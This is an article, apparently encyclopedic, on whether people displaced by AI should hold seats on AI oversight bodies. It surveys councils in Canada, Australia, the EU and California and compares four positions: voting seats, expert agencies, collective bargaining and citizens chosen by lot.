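# Seats for people displaced by AI on the bodies that oversee AI

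## AI oversight bodies and who sits on them now

An AI oversight body is a public or company body that sets, interprets or enforces rules for artificial intelligence (AI), or formally advises those who do. Most of the public ones created so far only advise. Governments have tended to fill them with researchers, company founders, investors and officials. Trade unions have spent several years asking for seats, and some governments have begun to provide them. A further proposal would give seats to people who have themselves lost work or income to AI. No AI body appears to have tried this, so the arguments for and against it rely heavily on the example of older institutions that seat workers or patients.

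A displaced person is someone who has lost a job, hours, pay or a way into an occupation because of AI, though it is often hard to establish whether AI caused a particular loss. The definition includes people who were never made redundant, such as a freelance translator who no longer gets commissions or a graduate who never gets a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors. Neither is likely to belong to a union, and unions hold nearly every existing labour seat.

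### Forms of a formal voice

An invited witness has the weakest formal voice, giving evidence when a body asks for it but taking no part in the decision. A transcript on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, shows an official of the Canadian Labour Congress, the country's main union federation, testifying before a parliamentary committee. The official asked for something stronger, a representative advisory council on AI. Evidence can also be written, like the Canadian Union of Public Employees' submission to a Senate committee studying AI (CUPE, 2026).

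A non-voting seat lets its holder attend meetings, see the papers and speak. Unlike a witness, the holder knows what is coming and is in the room while the other members make up their minds. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, has a non-voting observer's seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board alongside the member states, but no workers' organisation has one.

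The holder of a minority voting seat is a full member whom the others can outvote. On a body of thirteen that decides by simple majority, one member changes the result only when the other twelve split six to six, which will not happen often. Much of the value of a single seat may therefore come from what the holder learns and what they tell the other members before a vote.

A tripartite body has members from workers, employers, and government or independent experts. A group with an equal share of the votes can block a proposal, but it needs support from the other side or from whoever breaks ties to pass one. The Government of Canada's *Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* has three union leaders and three heads of employer associations, but it advises on labour policy in general and has no binding votes.

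No AI oversight body seems to give workers a veto, the strongest form of representation, which lets one group stop a decision alone. German works councils, which employees elect at their workplace, have something close to one. An employer needs the council's agreement before installing technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

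All of this measures a member's standing within a body but not the body's own power. Equal seats on a council that a minister is free to ignore can give members less influence than one vote on a regulator that issues binding rules.

A separate council is best placed beside the scale rather than on it. It is made up of people from the affected group and advises alongside the main body, but has no seat there. Its members can agree on a position without first having to persuade employers or engineers, but other people decide what happens to that position.

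### Canada: two councils

Canada has an AI council for labour, but its main AI council has no labour members. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced plans for the labour council in spring 2026, after meeting more than a dozen unions. In BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*, his office described it as a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry" and said workers should have a direct voice in shaping AI governance.

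The AI and Labour Advisory Council first met in September 2026. According to CUPE, which took part, it has representatives from 12 unions, as well as Solomon, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli, and Senator Hassan Yussuff, a former president of the Canadian Labour Congress. It advises the government on how AI affects workers and on the policies needed to govern AI.

CUPE's requests at that first meeting give some idea of what such a council will discuss. The union wanted a stronger privacy bill that would prohibit continuous surveillance of workers, ban biometric and emotion recognition at work, and stop employers from leaving discipline and dismissal to automated systems. It also wanted employers to give notice, consult unions before introducing AI, and negotiate over the effects on jobs. Only one request, for better Employment Insurance, was for people who lose their jobs. One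 union's list is not the council's agenda, but this focus on current workers is about what one would expect from organisations whose members mostly have jobs.

On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney named the members of a second body, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's announcement, gives it a far broader remit that includes faster adoption, national champions, sovereign AI infrastructure, safer AI, the protection of democracy and "ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI". The announcement lists only the members' names. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026), a report by the technology news site BetaKit, gives most of their affiliations.

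| Background | Members of the National Council |
|---|---|
| Research | Yoshua Bengio; Sanja Fidler (University of Toronto, formerly Nvidia); Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University); Valérie Pisano (Mila, an AI institute) |
| Investment, banking and consulting | Ajay Agrawal (Intrepid Growth Partners and Creative Destruction Lab); John Graham (CPP Investments); Jordan Jacobs (Radical Ventures); Eric Lamarre (McKinsey); Louis Vachon (formerly National Bank of Canada) |
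| Technology companies | Michelle Zatlyn (Cloudflare) |
| Government and parliament | Senator Thomas Pitfield; Jody Thomas (former national security adviser); Patrick Pichette (Digital Transformation Agency, ex officio) |

None of the thirteen comes from a union or other workers' organisation. The announcement promises a council of "thinkers, builders, researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants, and international experts", categories that don't obviously include labour representatives.

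The government's earlier AI Strategy Task Force, a temporary group that advised on the national strategy in 2025, included a representative of the union CUPE, although CUPE complained that ministers had excluded other unions and researchers on AI and work. Two task force members, Agrawal and Pichette, later joined the National Council, but the CUPE representative did not.

The National Council is also nearer to the centre of government. Carney will "play an active role" in setting its agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026), and a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, supports its work. The labour council deals with the AI ministry. Both bodies only advise. The labour council, which advises on how AI affects workers, meets separately from the National Council, which advises on the whole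 AI strategy, and none of the three politicians on the labour council sits on the National Council. The list of the country's AI advisory bodies from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, does not include the labour council.

That list does include an older body, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence of 2019, which unions have long wanted to join. The machinists' union asked for a seat, as reported in Canadian Manufacturing's *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers demands a seat*. PIPSC, a union of public service professionals, has called for union and community seats on the government's AI advisory committee. It has also called for a permanent joint committee of government and labour on AI, evidently not as a substitute for those seats.

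Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, individual members of the 2019 council serve in a personal capacity and may not represent their organisations. Only ex officio members, who sit because of their post, may put forward an organisation's view, and even they may not use the position for the organisation's gain. A union official appointed as an individual would therefore have to set aside the union's instructions, and a displaced person chosen by other displaced people to speak for them would have to set aside theirs. The department may also invite outsiders to attend for particular agenda items, but they would be there as witnesses rather than members.

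Canada's newest AI council mixes the two approaches. On 19 November 2026 ministers named twelve members of an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) describes some of them as labour leaders. The clearest case is Samuel Bischoff of the Directors Guild of Canada, a labour organisation for people who make film and television. He sits with music and book publishers, a games studio, an AI music company and academics, so his is a minority seat on an advisory body. The seat is still of some interest because cultural work is often freelance, and freelancers who stop getting commissions receive no redundancy notice.

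### Australia: one table and no veto

Australia's AI Employment and Workplaces Forum brings together unions, employers and government. It held its first ministerial-level meeting on 29 April 2026, according to *Government, unions, employers to collaborate on AI through new forum* (Hollingworth, 2026). Amanda Rishworth, the minister for employment and workplace relations, chairs the forum, and the Australian Government's *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* directory entry lists eleven other members.

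At least three of the forum's members are union officials. Sally McManus is secretary and Joseph Mitchell assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation. Gerard Dwyer is national secretary of the shop workers' union, according to the John Curtin Research Centre's *For All of Us* (2026). The chief executives of the Business Council of Australia, the Australian Industry Group and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry are also members, according to *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* in the human-resources magazine HRD. The forum is to meet at least three times a year.

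Unions have a stronger formal position on the Australian forum than on any of the Canadian AI councils, because they face employers directly and in comparable numbers. But the forum has little power. The Australian Government classes it as a "non-statutory advisory structure", and its job is to discuss AI's effects on the labour market and inform policy under the National AI Plan.

Papers that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law show what members can do in practice. The department was reviewing whether Australia's laws on employment and on health and safety at work were adequate for AI, on matters such as surveillance, consultation, redundancy and the intensification of work. The minister's brief for the first meeting included asking members where they saw gaps in the law and which case studies would show the risks. The department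 planned to discuss the review at the second meeting and to consult the three sides before publication. Officials had already held early discussions with a tripartite working group on AI. Members of the forum can therefore comment on a government document in draft, which few witnesses can do. Ministers still decide whether to publish it and whether to change the law.

The day before the meeting, Rishworth told a business audience in the speech *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney* that "Tripartism does not, and should not, involve a right of veto" and that the forum would be no "silver bullet". HRD took the remark about a veto to mean that unions would get no power to stop an employer from deploying AI, and read it as reassurance for business groups. The minister's words could also rule out a veto over the forum's conclusions. The measures HRD reports unions seeking, six months' notice of AI-related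 job cuts and stronger duties on employers to consult, do not amount to a veto.

Australia is planning a more powerful body. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister announced legislation that would set mandatory AI protections and create a dedicated regulator to enforce them. ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* notes that on the same day the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts, along with outsourcing, as it increased its use of AI. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* summarises a parliamentary committee report from later that month, which also proposed an AI safety regulator and urged earlier consultation between employers and workers. The legislation is still to come. A labour seat on a regulator that can impose penalties would be different from a place on the forum, which is all unions have so far.

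### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for an advisory forum (Article 67) that gives advice and technical expertise to the European Commission and the Artificial Intelligence Board. A separate scientific panel of independent experts supports enforcement. The Commission appoints the forum's members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, for two-year terms that it may extend to four years. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and the article lists industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia as groups to include. The EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity are permanent members, as are three standards bodies.

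Article 67 does not name trade unions. The Act includes them only through recital 150, part of its explanatory preamble, which describes civil society as "including the social partners", the EU's term for unions and employers' organisations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no entitlement of its own. The Commission can therefore appoint a union to the forum but does not have to reserve a place for one. Forum members have no vote on the Board. At most, the Board may invite the forum's representatives to its sub-groups as observers.

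California reserves seats for labour on a consortium that is to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. The consortium is set up by SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that mainly covers the safety duties of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Three of the 14 members must represent "impacted workforce labor organizations", and the Speaker of the state Assembly appoints them. The other members are four representatives of academic institutions and national laboratories, four technical experts, and three representatives of ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups.

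If the consortium needs eight of its fourteen votes to adopt a proposal and the three labour members vote together, they decide the outcome when five, six or seven of the other eleven members are in favour. With four or fewer in favour, the proposal fails however labour votes, and with eight or more it passes. The labour votes therefore matter only when the other members are closely divided.

The consortium is only loosely an oversight body. It draws up a framework for public computing power and who should have access to it. The state's attorney general enforces the safety duties in SB 53, and the law gives labour no seat in that work. The provisions on the consortium take effect only once the legislature has voted money for them.

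### No reserved seat for displaced people

None of these bodies reserves a seat for people displaced by AI. As far as the public record shows, no other AI oversight body does either, including Washington State's AI task force, which includes labour representation. California's wording comes closest because it refers to an "impacted" workforce, but the seats go to labour organisations. The law allows a union to nominate either a member who has lost a job to AI or a full-time official.

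The Government of Canada's Union-Led Advisory Table, which was not specifically about AI, advised on helping mid-career workers in at-risk jobs and on the needs of workers in industries facing disruption. The government selected its 15 members, all labour leaders, for their leadership and their knowledge of labour market issues. The stated criteria did not include having lost an occupation.

### Two older precedents

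There is no AI body to study, so the nearest evidence comes from institutions that have seated affected people for decades. Codetermination laws give workers the right to share in running a firm, including by electing members of its board. West Germany gave workers half the seats on supervisory boards in coal and steel in 1951. In 1976 it extended near-parity to other companies with more than 2,000 employees, where the chair, normally from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Because the rules have applied to some firms and not to similar ones, economists can compare the two. However, the seats belong to the workforce and its unions, so an employee who loses their job also loses their seat, just when a displaced person's claim to one would begin.

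In a health technology appraisal, a committee judges the evidence on a treatment and recommends whether a health system should pay for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has carried out these appraisals in England since it was founded in 1999. Its committees include lay members, who bring a public or patient view and take part in decisions as full members. The committees also hear from patient experts, who are patients or carers giving evidence on one treatment and have no vote. Patients resemble displaced people in ways that board members with secure jobs do not. Like people who lose an occupation, patients may have no organisation in common, and the decisions that affect them depend on technical evidence and on costs that everyone else will share.

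## Four views on how displaced people should be heard

Supporters of giving displaced people a hearing disagree about where they should get it. Some would reserve voting seats for them on the bodies that oversee AI. Others would leave decisions to experts who take evidence from displaced people and answer to an elected legislature. American labour organisations focus mostly on collective bargaining and on boards that set standards for a whole industry. Still others would turn to citizens chosen by lot from the general public. These approaches can be combined, and some labour groups want both seats and bargaining.

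### Voting seats

The case for seats starts from the idea that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Warren (2017) calls this a very basic intuition about democracy in *The All Affected Interests Principle*. Political theorists have turned it into the all-affected principle. In its simplest form, the principle is that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects their interests.

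The philosopher Robert Goodin set out the most expansive version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he defended it against the view that history or shared sentiment settles who belongs to a political community. If that were right, Goodin replies, democratic theory would give no grounds for objecting to a state that let only one person in a thousand vote, and the campaigns to enfranchise women and the working class could not have appealed to democracy. Goodin finds this absurd and concludes that democratic principles must cover who takes part as well as how they decide.

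His version gives a say to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. If only the actual decision counted, nobody could know who was entitled to take part until the decision had been made. An AI council that never put redundancy on its agenda could also claim that its work did not affect people facing redundancy.

The principle fits displaced people awkwardly because it bases a person's claim to be heard on what an oversight body might do next, not on what has already happened to that person. A translator who lost her commissions last year has a great deal at stake in a decision on retraining money or on payment for the use of past translations, but a rule that employers must give notice before replacing staff comes too late to help her.

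In Goodin's account of people who cannot vote, young children, infirm elderly people and future generations need guardians. A good guardian knows enough to judge their interests and is willing to act on them. Goodin does not discuss unemployment, but a displaced person might also be a good guardian for workers who will lose their jobs later. She would then hold the seat more for her knowledge than for her own stake.

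Goodin's principle is about who should vote on laws, and most displaced people can already vote in general elections. Supporters of seats must therefore also argue that a general election gives displaced people too little say over what an oversight body does. This is plausible for a regulator that makes detailed rules with little public attention, but less so for an advisory council whose proposals still need approval from a minister and a parliament.

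#### If everyone is affected

The standard objection is that AI affects almost everybody. Patients, pupils, artists, investors and customers who pay lower prices all have something at stake, so the principle seems to single out no one. Goodin accepts this and concludes that in an ideal world everyone on earth would be entitled to vote on everything. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because people with no stake in a question would vote at random and their votes would cancel out.

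That answer may work for an electorate, but a council with thirteen seats cannot include everyone, and giving a seat to one group leaves fewer for the others. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the whole approach, concedes that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one but points out that the principle, read this way, can no longer draw the boundaries theorists wanted it for. It also observes that if rights to take part rest on interests, it is far from obvious that those rights should be equal.

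Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat that last point as a strength in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They hold that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. One person, one vote is a special case that suits general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. Where stakes differ a lot, equal votes let people with little at stake outvote those with the most to lose. Feeling strongly about an issue does not give anyone extra power, because stakes are not just preferences.

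Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use an example with three people and three proposals to show the effect of weighting votes by stake. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. Suppose each person's share of the vote is instead their stake divided by the sum of everyone's stakes. If the most affected person has a stake of 10 and the others have 2 each, that person holds 10/14 of the vote, or 71%. All three proposals then pass, and each person gets the one that matters most to them.

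The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many seats displaced people could claim. Suppose they are 1% of the population and each has 20 times as much at stake in a body's decisions as anyone else. Their share of the total stake is 0.20 out of 1.19, or about 17%, which is about two seats on a body of thirteen. If the multiple is only five, their share falls to about 5%, or less than one seat. To reach half the votes, they would need a multiple of 99. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but on most plausible numbers the argument supports a minority of seats, not parity or a veto.

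An obvious drawback of proportional power is that the owners of AI companies have large stakes too. Angell and Huseby answer that the amount of money involved does not determine the strength of an interest. They base the principle on personal autonomy, and think it reasonable to give autonomy more weight when a person has little of it. A few poor people about to lose a site central to their way of life could therefore outweigh a billionaire with an investment at risk. Still, they accept that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor people because they have many interests.

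Other proposals distribute voting power differently. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total to divide among the decisions that affect them, so a displaced person could use most of hers on AI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would adjust voting power by how well off people are, which should favour someone living on unemployment benefit. Angell and Huseby reject both proposals and would base a person's voting power in each decision on her stake in it. If they are right, a permanent seat with one full vote on everything only approximates the power its holder should have. She would have too little on retraining and possibly too much on the security of model weights.

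The rival all-subjected principle holds that those who must obey a law should have a say in making it. This is less helpful to displaced people, because most AI rules bind developers and the firms that use their systems. Displaced people would have only the claim they share with every other citizen. But *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) tries to give the principle its most credible form and concludes that even that form has problems.

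#### A third party at the table

The other main argument for seats is that when nobody is watching, a firm can capture its regulator, meaning that it steers decisions towards its own interests and away from the public purpose. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made this argument in *Tripartism*, an article first published in 1991. Regulators and firms deal with each other year after year, and both gain from cooperating. The firm complies without a court case, and the regulator does not impose its heaviest penalties for every lapse. But the conditions that let them build trust also let the firm capture the regulator.

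The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, make one agency cover several industries, and rotate staff before they get too friendly with the firms. Ayres and Braithwaite object that all three also prevent useful cooperation. They propose keeping the relationship and adding a public interest group that sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can take the firm to court if the regulator will not. A firm then gains little by winning over the regulator, because the group knows about the deal and can act on it.

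Braithwaite puts the point more bluntly in *Responsive regulation*, writing that without a third party, "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". The original article, by contrast, reaches the surprising conclusion that some forms of capture are desirable. It objects only to harmful capture, not to every friendly understanding between an inspector and a firm.

The argument has some force for AI, since a regulator will depend on a few developers for information about their own systems. But it does not apply only to displaced people. Any watchful group with no stake in the industry's profits could be the third party, and a consumer or safety organisation may be quicker to spot a lenient test of a dangerous model. Displaced people have the advantage when the deal concerns jobs, for example if a regulator accepts a company's assurance that its product only assists staff.

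A seat is also only one of the three powers. Members of Australia's forum have a seat and see some draft documents, but the forum gives them no enforcement power. Critics doubt even the full scheme. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. On this view, a third party also needs oversight because it has interests of its own.

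In *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (October 2026), the think tank New America takes the related view that standing depends on organising worker and community groups and giving them the resources to take part where key decisions are made. A displaced person who joins a council alone, with no staff to read the papers and nobody to report back to, would have a vote but arguably not standing. This emphasis on organisations leaves a difficulty for people who have no organisation to join.

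### Expert bodies that answer to legislatures

Many people who want strong AI oversight would not reserve seats for any affected group. They think technical decisions belong to people with technical knowledge, and decisions about who gains and who loses belong to elected politicians. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave a classic defence of this division in *Regulating Europe* (1996). He argues that legislatures delegate to independent agencies because they lack expertise themselves and because governments facing elections are tempted to abandon sensible long-term rules. An agency earns its legitimacy through clear legal aims, published reasons for its decisions, court review and the quality of its work. Majone adds that agencies should not handle redistribution, since taking from some people to give to others requires a majority's consent.

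On this view, displaced people are asking for both a say in how AI is overseen and compensation for their losses, and the two requests belong in different places. Experts should judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since losing a job in a call centre gives a person no special insight into that question. Whether society should compensate that person is a question of redistribution, on which a committee of engineers has no special authority. Displaced people should take that question to the legislature, which they help elect and which controls public spending.

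A 2023 framework for an AI law, proposed by US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, shows what this might look like. It would create an independent oversight body to license the developers of advanced models and monitor AI's economic effects, including effects on employment. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The body would therefore study displacement, but the framework reserves no seats for displaced people. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts reflects similar thinking.

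Displaced people would be witnesses in such a system, but they could still have influence. A legislature can require an agency to hold hearings in places that have lost many jobs, publish the evidence, and explain in writing why it did or did not act on it. Legislators can then question the agency's head in public, change its mandate or cut its budget, none of which an outvoted committee member can do.

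Supporters of expert bodies worry most about distraction. A nine-member safety body might have to decide whether a developer has tested a new model well enough to release it, with eight members evenly split and the ninth holding a seat for displaced people. If the ninth member votes against release because the model would put more accountants out of work, the body has made employment policy instead of a safety decision. If the developer wins that vote by promising to keep some jobs, the result is worse, because an inadequately tested model goes on the market. Even without such a bargain, discussing redundancy terms leaves members less time for biosecurity.

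The worry is serious for a body with a narrow safety remit. It is weaker for one with a broad remit, such as Canada's National Council, because its task includes making sure that all Canadians prosper from AI, and jobs are part of that. Existing bodies also don't exclude everyone with an interest in the outcome. The same council has members from investment firms with a stake in faster adoption, so excluding only people with an interest in slower adoption would not make it neutral.

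Safety and labour groups sometimes campaign together. In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The labour-aligned Economic Policy Institute helped organise the letter and published it as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and the Future of Life Institute might still not want a displaced worker voting on safety tests.

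A harder problem for this view is that displaced people may be few, scattered across constituencies and unsure whether they lost their work because of AI. Politicians can safely ignore such a group, as they often have after earlier waves of job loss. Majone's division of labour protects displaced people only if someone in the legislature takes up their case.

### Collective bargaining and standards boards

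Most of the American labour movement sees the weakness of unions as the main problem, rather than the membership of AI councils. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 Economic Policy Institute brief by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, starts from the claim that workers need countervailing power because employers are deploying AI in a labour market already tilted against them. Workers know best how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need, but an employer can ignore what they know. A union can make the employer negotiate. Poydock and Sanders want Congress to pass measures such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and bargain.

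Supporters of this view can point to contracts. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) describes how Hollywood writers struck for five months in 2023 and won the right to decide whether to use AI in their creative work. Studios may not credit AI as a writer or use it to undercut minimum pay. Video game performers struck for nearly a year, and their 2025 agreement requires companies to get a performer's informed consent before using a digital replica of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike. The writers won their terms without a seat on an advisory council, and no such council has given workers anything as definite.

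Law, finance and office administration, however, are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionised, according to the same article. Researchers at the Brookings Institution call this pattern the "Great Mismatch". Overall, unions represented only 11.2% of American workers in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*, less than a third of the share in the 1950s. Employer-by-employer bargaining will not soon reach a paralegal in a small firm, so much of the recent discussion concerns bargaining across whole industries.

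Sectoral bargaining and wage or standards boards both set terms for an industry, but they give workers different kinds of power. In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with a group of employers, and the agreement binds every workplace in the industry. Union members can shape the demands through their union's elections and meetings. On a wage or standards board, representatives of workers and employers usually recommend standards to a government agency or legislature, which decides whether to adopt them, though some boards can set certain standards themselves. A governor, legislative leader or labour agency normally appoints the board's members, and union members have no direct part in choosing their representatives or approving the result.

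A standards board is therefore closer to an AI oversight body with labour seats than to a union contract. Its value depends on its design and on politics. The Economic Policy Institute reports early signs that Minnesota's Nursing Home Workforce Standards Board is more effective than some others, and mentions its ability to hire its own staff, a clear procedure for the state to adopt its standards, and a role for workers in enforcing them. After 1938 the US federal government set up industry committees that raised wage floors in low-paid sectors such as garment making, but it disbanded them in the late 1940s as part of a compromise over the minimum wage.

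Some reformers want boards like these to deal with AI. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes state boards that would set binding pay floors and oversee the use of technology across the occupations in a sector. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026), by Patrick Oakford, covers industry standards boards and sectoral bargaining. Oakford complains that policymakers who concentrate on AI give labour reform no serious attention.

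Oakford's most contentious proposal is for Congress to lift federal preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. Under preemption, the National Labor Relations Act prevents states from making their own laws on most private-sector bargaining. Lifting it would let a state act without waiting for a national overhaul of labour law.

Other supporters of unions think this could backfire. *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (Rhinehart, 2026) does not discuss Oakford's version, but warns against loosening preemption in general. Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), argues that preemption has also stopped hostile states from weakening unions, and Republicans control the whole government in more states than Democrats do. An exception limited to AI would carry less risk than a general one, but it would still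 need a definition of AI-related technology that employers could not stretch. Rhinehart prefers to make it easier for workers to demand joint bargaining under existing federal law. She sees some use for wage boards but calls them "no substitute for unions".

States can experiment where the federal act does not apply. Massachusetts and California have passed laws on sectoral bargaining for rideshare drivers, whom federal law does not treat as employees, and legislators in Illinois have passed a similar one. Companies must give the state a list of their drivers. Once 5% to 10% of drivers, depending on the state, express interest in a union, the state shares the list with that union. When 25% to 50% sign up, the state certifies the union and the companies have to bargain. Massachusetts certified the first such union in May 2026. The *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026), from Harvard's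 Center for Labor and Just Economy, offers states a model law that could cover other workers whom the federal act leaves out.

This looks promising for freelancers, but less so for those AI has already displaced. The rideshare system needs a list of workers and a company to bargain with. Nobody keeps a list of translators who no longer get commissions, and the agencies that used to hire them have little reason to negotiate. A driver who loses the work to a robotaxi also drops out of the group the union represents. Bargaining can slow displacement or make employers pay for it in advance. It offers much less after the job ends, although a union can negotiate severance pay or a right to be rehired first.

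The labour movement has policies for people who have lost their jobs. The first brief in the Economic Policy Institute's series, which precedes the one on bargaining, is about unemployment insurance and a better safety net. In its AI agenda, the AFL-CIO demands that companies explore serious retraining instead of a "low-quality band-aid", according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*. In these proposals, displaced people mainly receive help that unions and legislators have designed for them, and they have no distinct voice.

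Some labour advocates also see a drawback in focusing on AI at all. Celine McNicholas of the Economic Policy Institute has said that giving AI deployment disproportionate attention while neglecting other reforms would suit exploitative employers. The argument could extend to seats, since a union official on an AI council would have less time for organising, and a government could point to the official's presence instead of changing labour law.

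Others would combine the two approaches. In *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power*, Elizabeth Wilkins, president of the Roosevelt Institute, calls for sectoral bargaining and compulsory worker representation on companies' decision-making boards. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* recommends new bargaining rights, workers on boards, and a duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. IPPR also wants workers to have access to communities of people with similar experiences, which is one of the few ideas in this part of the debate that would help displaced people organise as a group of their own.

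### Citizens chosen by lot

Advocates of citizens' panels object that unions, employers and campaigners each speak for only part of the public. A panel chosen by lot is meant to resemble the public as a whole. Organisers typically invite a random sample of households, then draw the members from those who accept so that the panel matches the population on age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, and write recommendations.

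Belgium held such a panel on AI in early 2024, when it had the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss how Europe should approach AI. Their recommendations were advisory. The panel was also temporary, so its members could not follow what officials did with their advice the way members of a standing council can.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the broader case for selection by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). It gives everyone an equal chance of taking part, which elections and appointments do not. It also brings together people who think about a problem in different ways, and she argues that this diversity can help a group find better answers than a more uniform group of able people would. In practice, selection by lot also prevents a company from cultivating panel members for years in advance, since nobody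 knows who they will be, and members do not have to keep a seat or please a federation.

For displacement, a panel's main attraction is that its members have to consider both the people an AI system harms and the people it helps. The same system may put medical secretaries out of work and shorten patients' waiting times. A representative of the secretaries has a duty to press their case, whereas a cross-section of the public includes people who have worried about losing a job and people who have waited for a scan, and can ask what each group owes the other. If such a panel hears from displaced people and then recommends generous compensation, politicians will find it hard to dismiss the recommendation as special pleading.

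The drawback is that the lottery may select no displaced people. If AI has displaced one adult in fifty, a panel of sixty will include about one displaced person on average, with a 30% chance of including none. If it has displaced one in a hundred, that chance rises to 55%. People in insecure circumstances may also be less likely to accept an invitation, unless the organisers pay them and cover childcare. A larger panel or a quota for people who have lost work would help. But a quota would require someone to decide which groups deserve guaranteed places, which the lottery was supposed to avoid.

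Without displaced people as members, a panel would learn about displacement from witnesses. That may be enough, since jurors decide cases about injuries they have never suffered. But relying on witnesses gives a lot of power to whoever chooses them and frames the question. A government that asks a panel how to speed up the adoption of AI will get a different answer from one that asks who should bear the cost.

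### Where the views part

The disagreement is about five questions, and each view leads to a different prediction on each. Few advocates have explicitly stated all of their view's predictions, but the predictions follow from their arguments.

| Question | Voting seats | Expert bodies | Bargaining and standards boards | Citizens chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can speak for displaced people? | People who have lost work, with an organisation behind them | Elected legislators, using displaced people's evidence | Unions, if they can organise exposed sectors | A cross-section of the public that has heard from them |
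| Do seats change decisions? | Yes, through information and argument even where votes are few | Not for the better; good evidence would do as much | Only if members have bargaining power outside the room | Not much, because members defend fixed positions |
| Do seats invite capture? | No, they make capture by industry harder | Yes, they bring another interest inside | Yes, if the government picks compliant members | Yes, whereas a lottery is hard to lobby |
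| Do seats conflict with expertise requirements? | No, experience of displacement is a form of expertise | Yes, on technical and safety questions | No, workers are the experts on their own jobs | No need for seats, because experts can brief ordinary people |
| Do seats make decisions more accepted? | Yes, even among displaced people who lose the vote | Less than good reasons and good results do | Only if they bring better terms | Less than a panel that resembles the public |

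Evidence on whether seats change decisions needs care because the views differ about how a seat works. If lay members or worker directors hardly ever cast the vote that breaks an even split, that is evidence against seats only for someone who expected them to work through votes. Supporters who stress information would look at whether other members ask different questions or drop a proposal before it reaches a vote. Supporters of bargaining would compare bodies whose worker members have a strong union behind them with bodies whose worker members do not. If both kinds of body make similar decisions, outside power matters less than supporters of bargaining think.

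The answers can also conflict. A member with closer ties to an organisation has a better claim to speak for other people, but also a greater risk of putting the organisation's interests first. Training a displaced person in the technical material could make them more effective but less typical of the people the seat is for. A body might gain acceptance by adding a seat that changes nothing, but it could lose that acceptance once displaced people notice.

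## Who can speak for people displaced by AI

Nobody has a list of people displaced by AI like the records a company keeps of its employees or a hospital of its patients, and there is no reliable test for who belongs on one. An insurance clerk who loses her job may not know whether her employer gave her work to software, moved it abroad or had less of it. All three can happen in the same reorganisation. Anyone who wants to reserve a seat for displaced people must first decide how to recognise them, and employers hold most of the evidence.

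### What employers report

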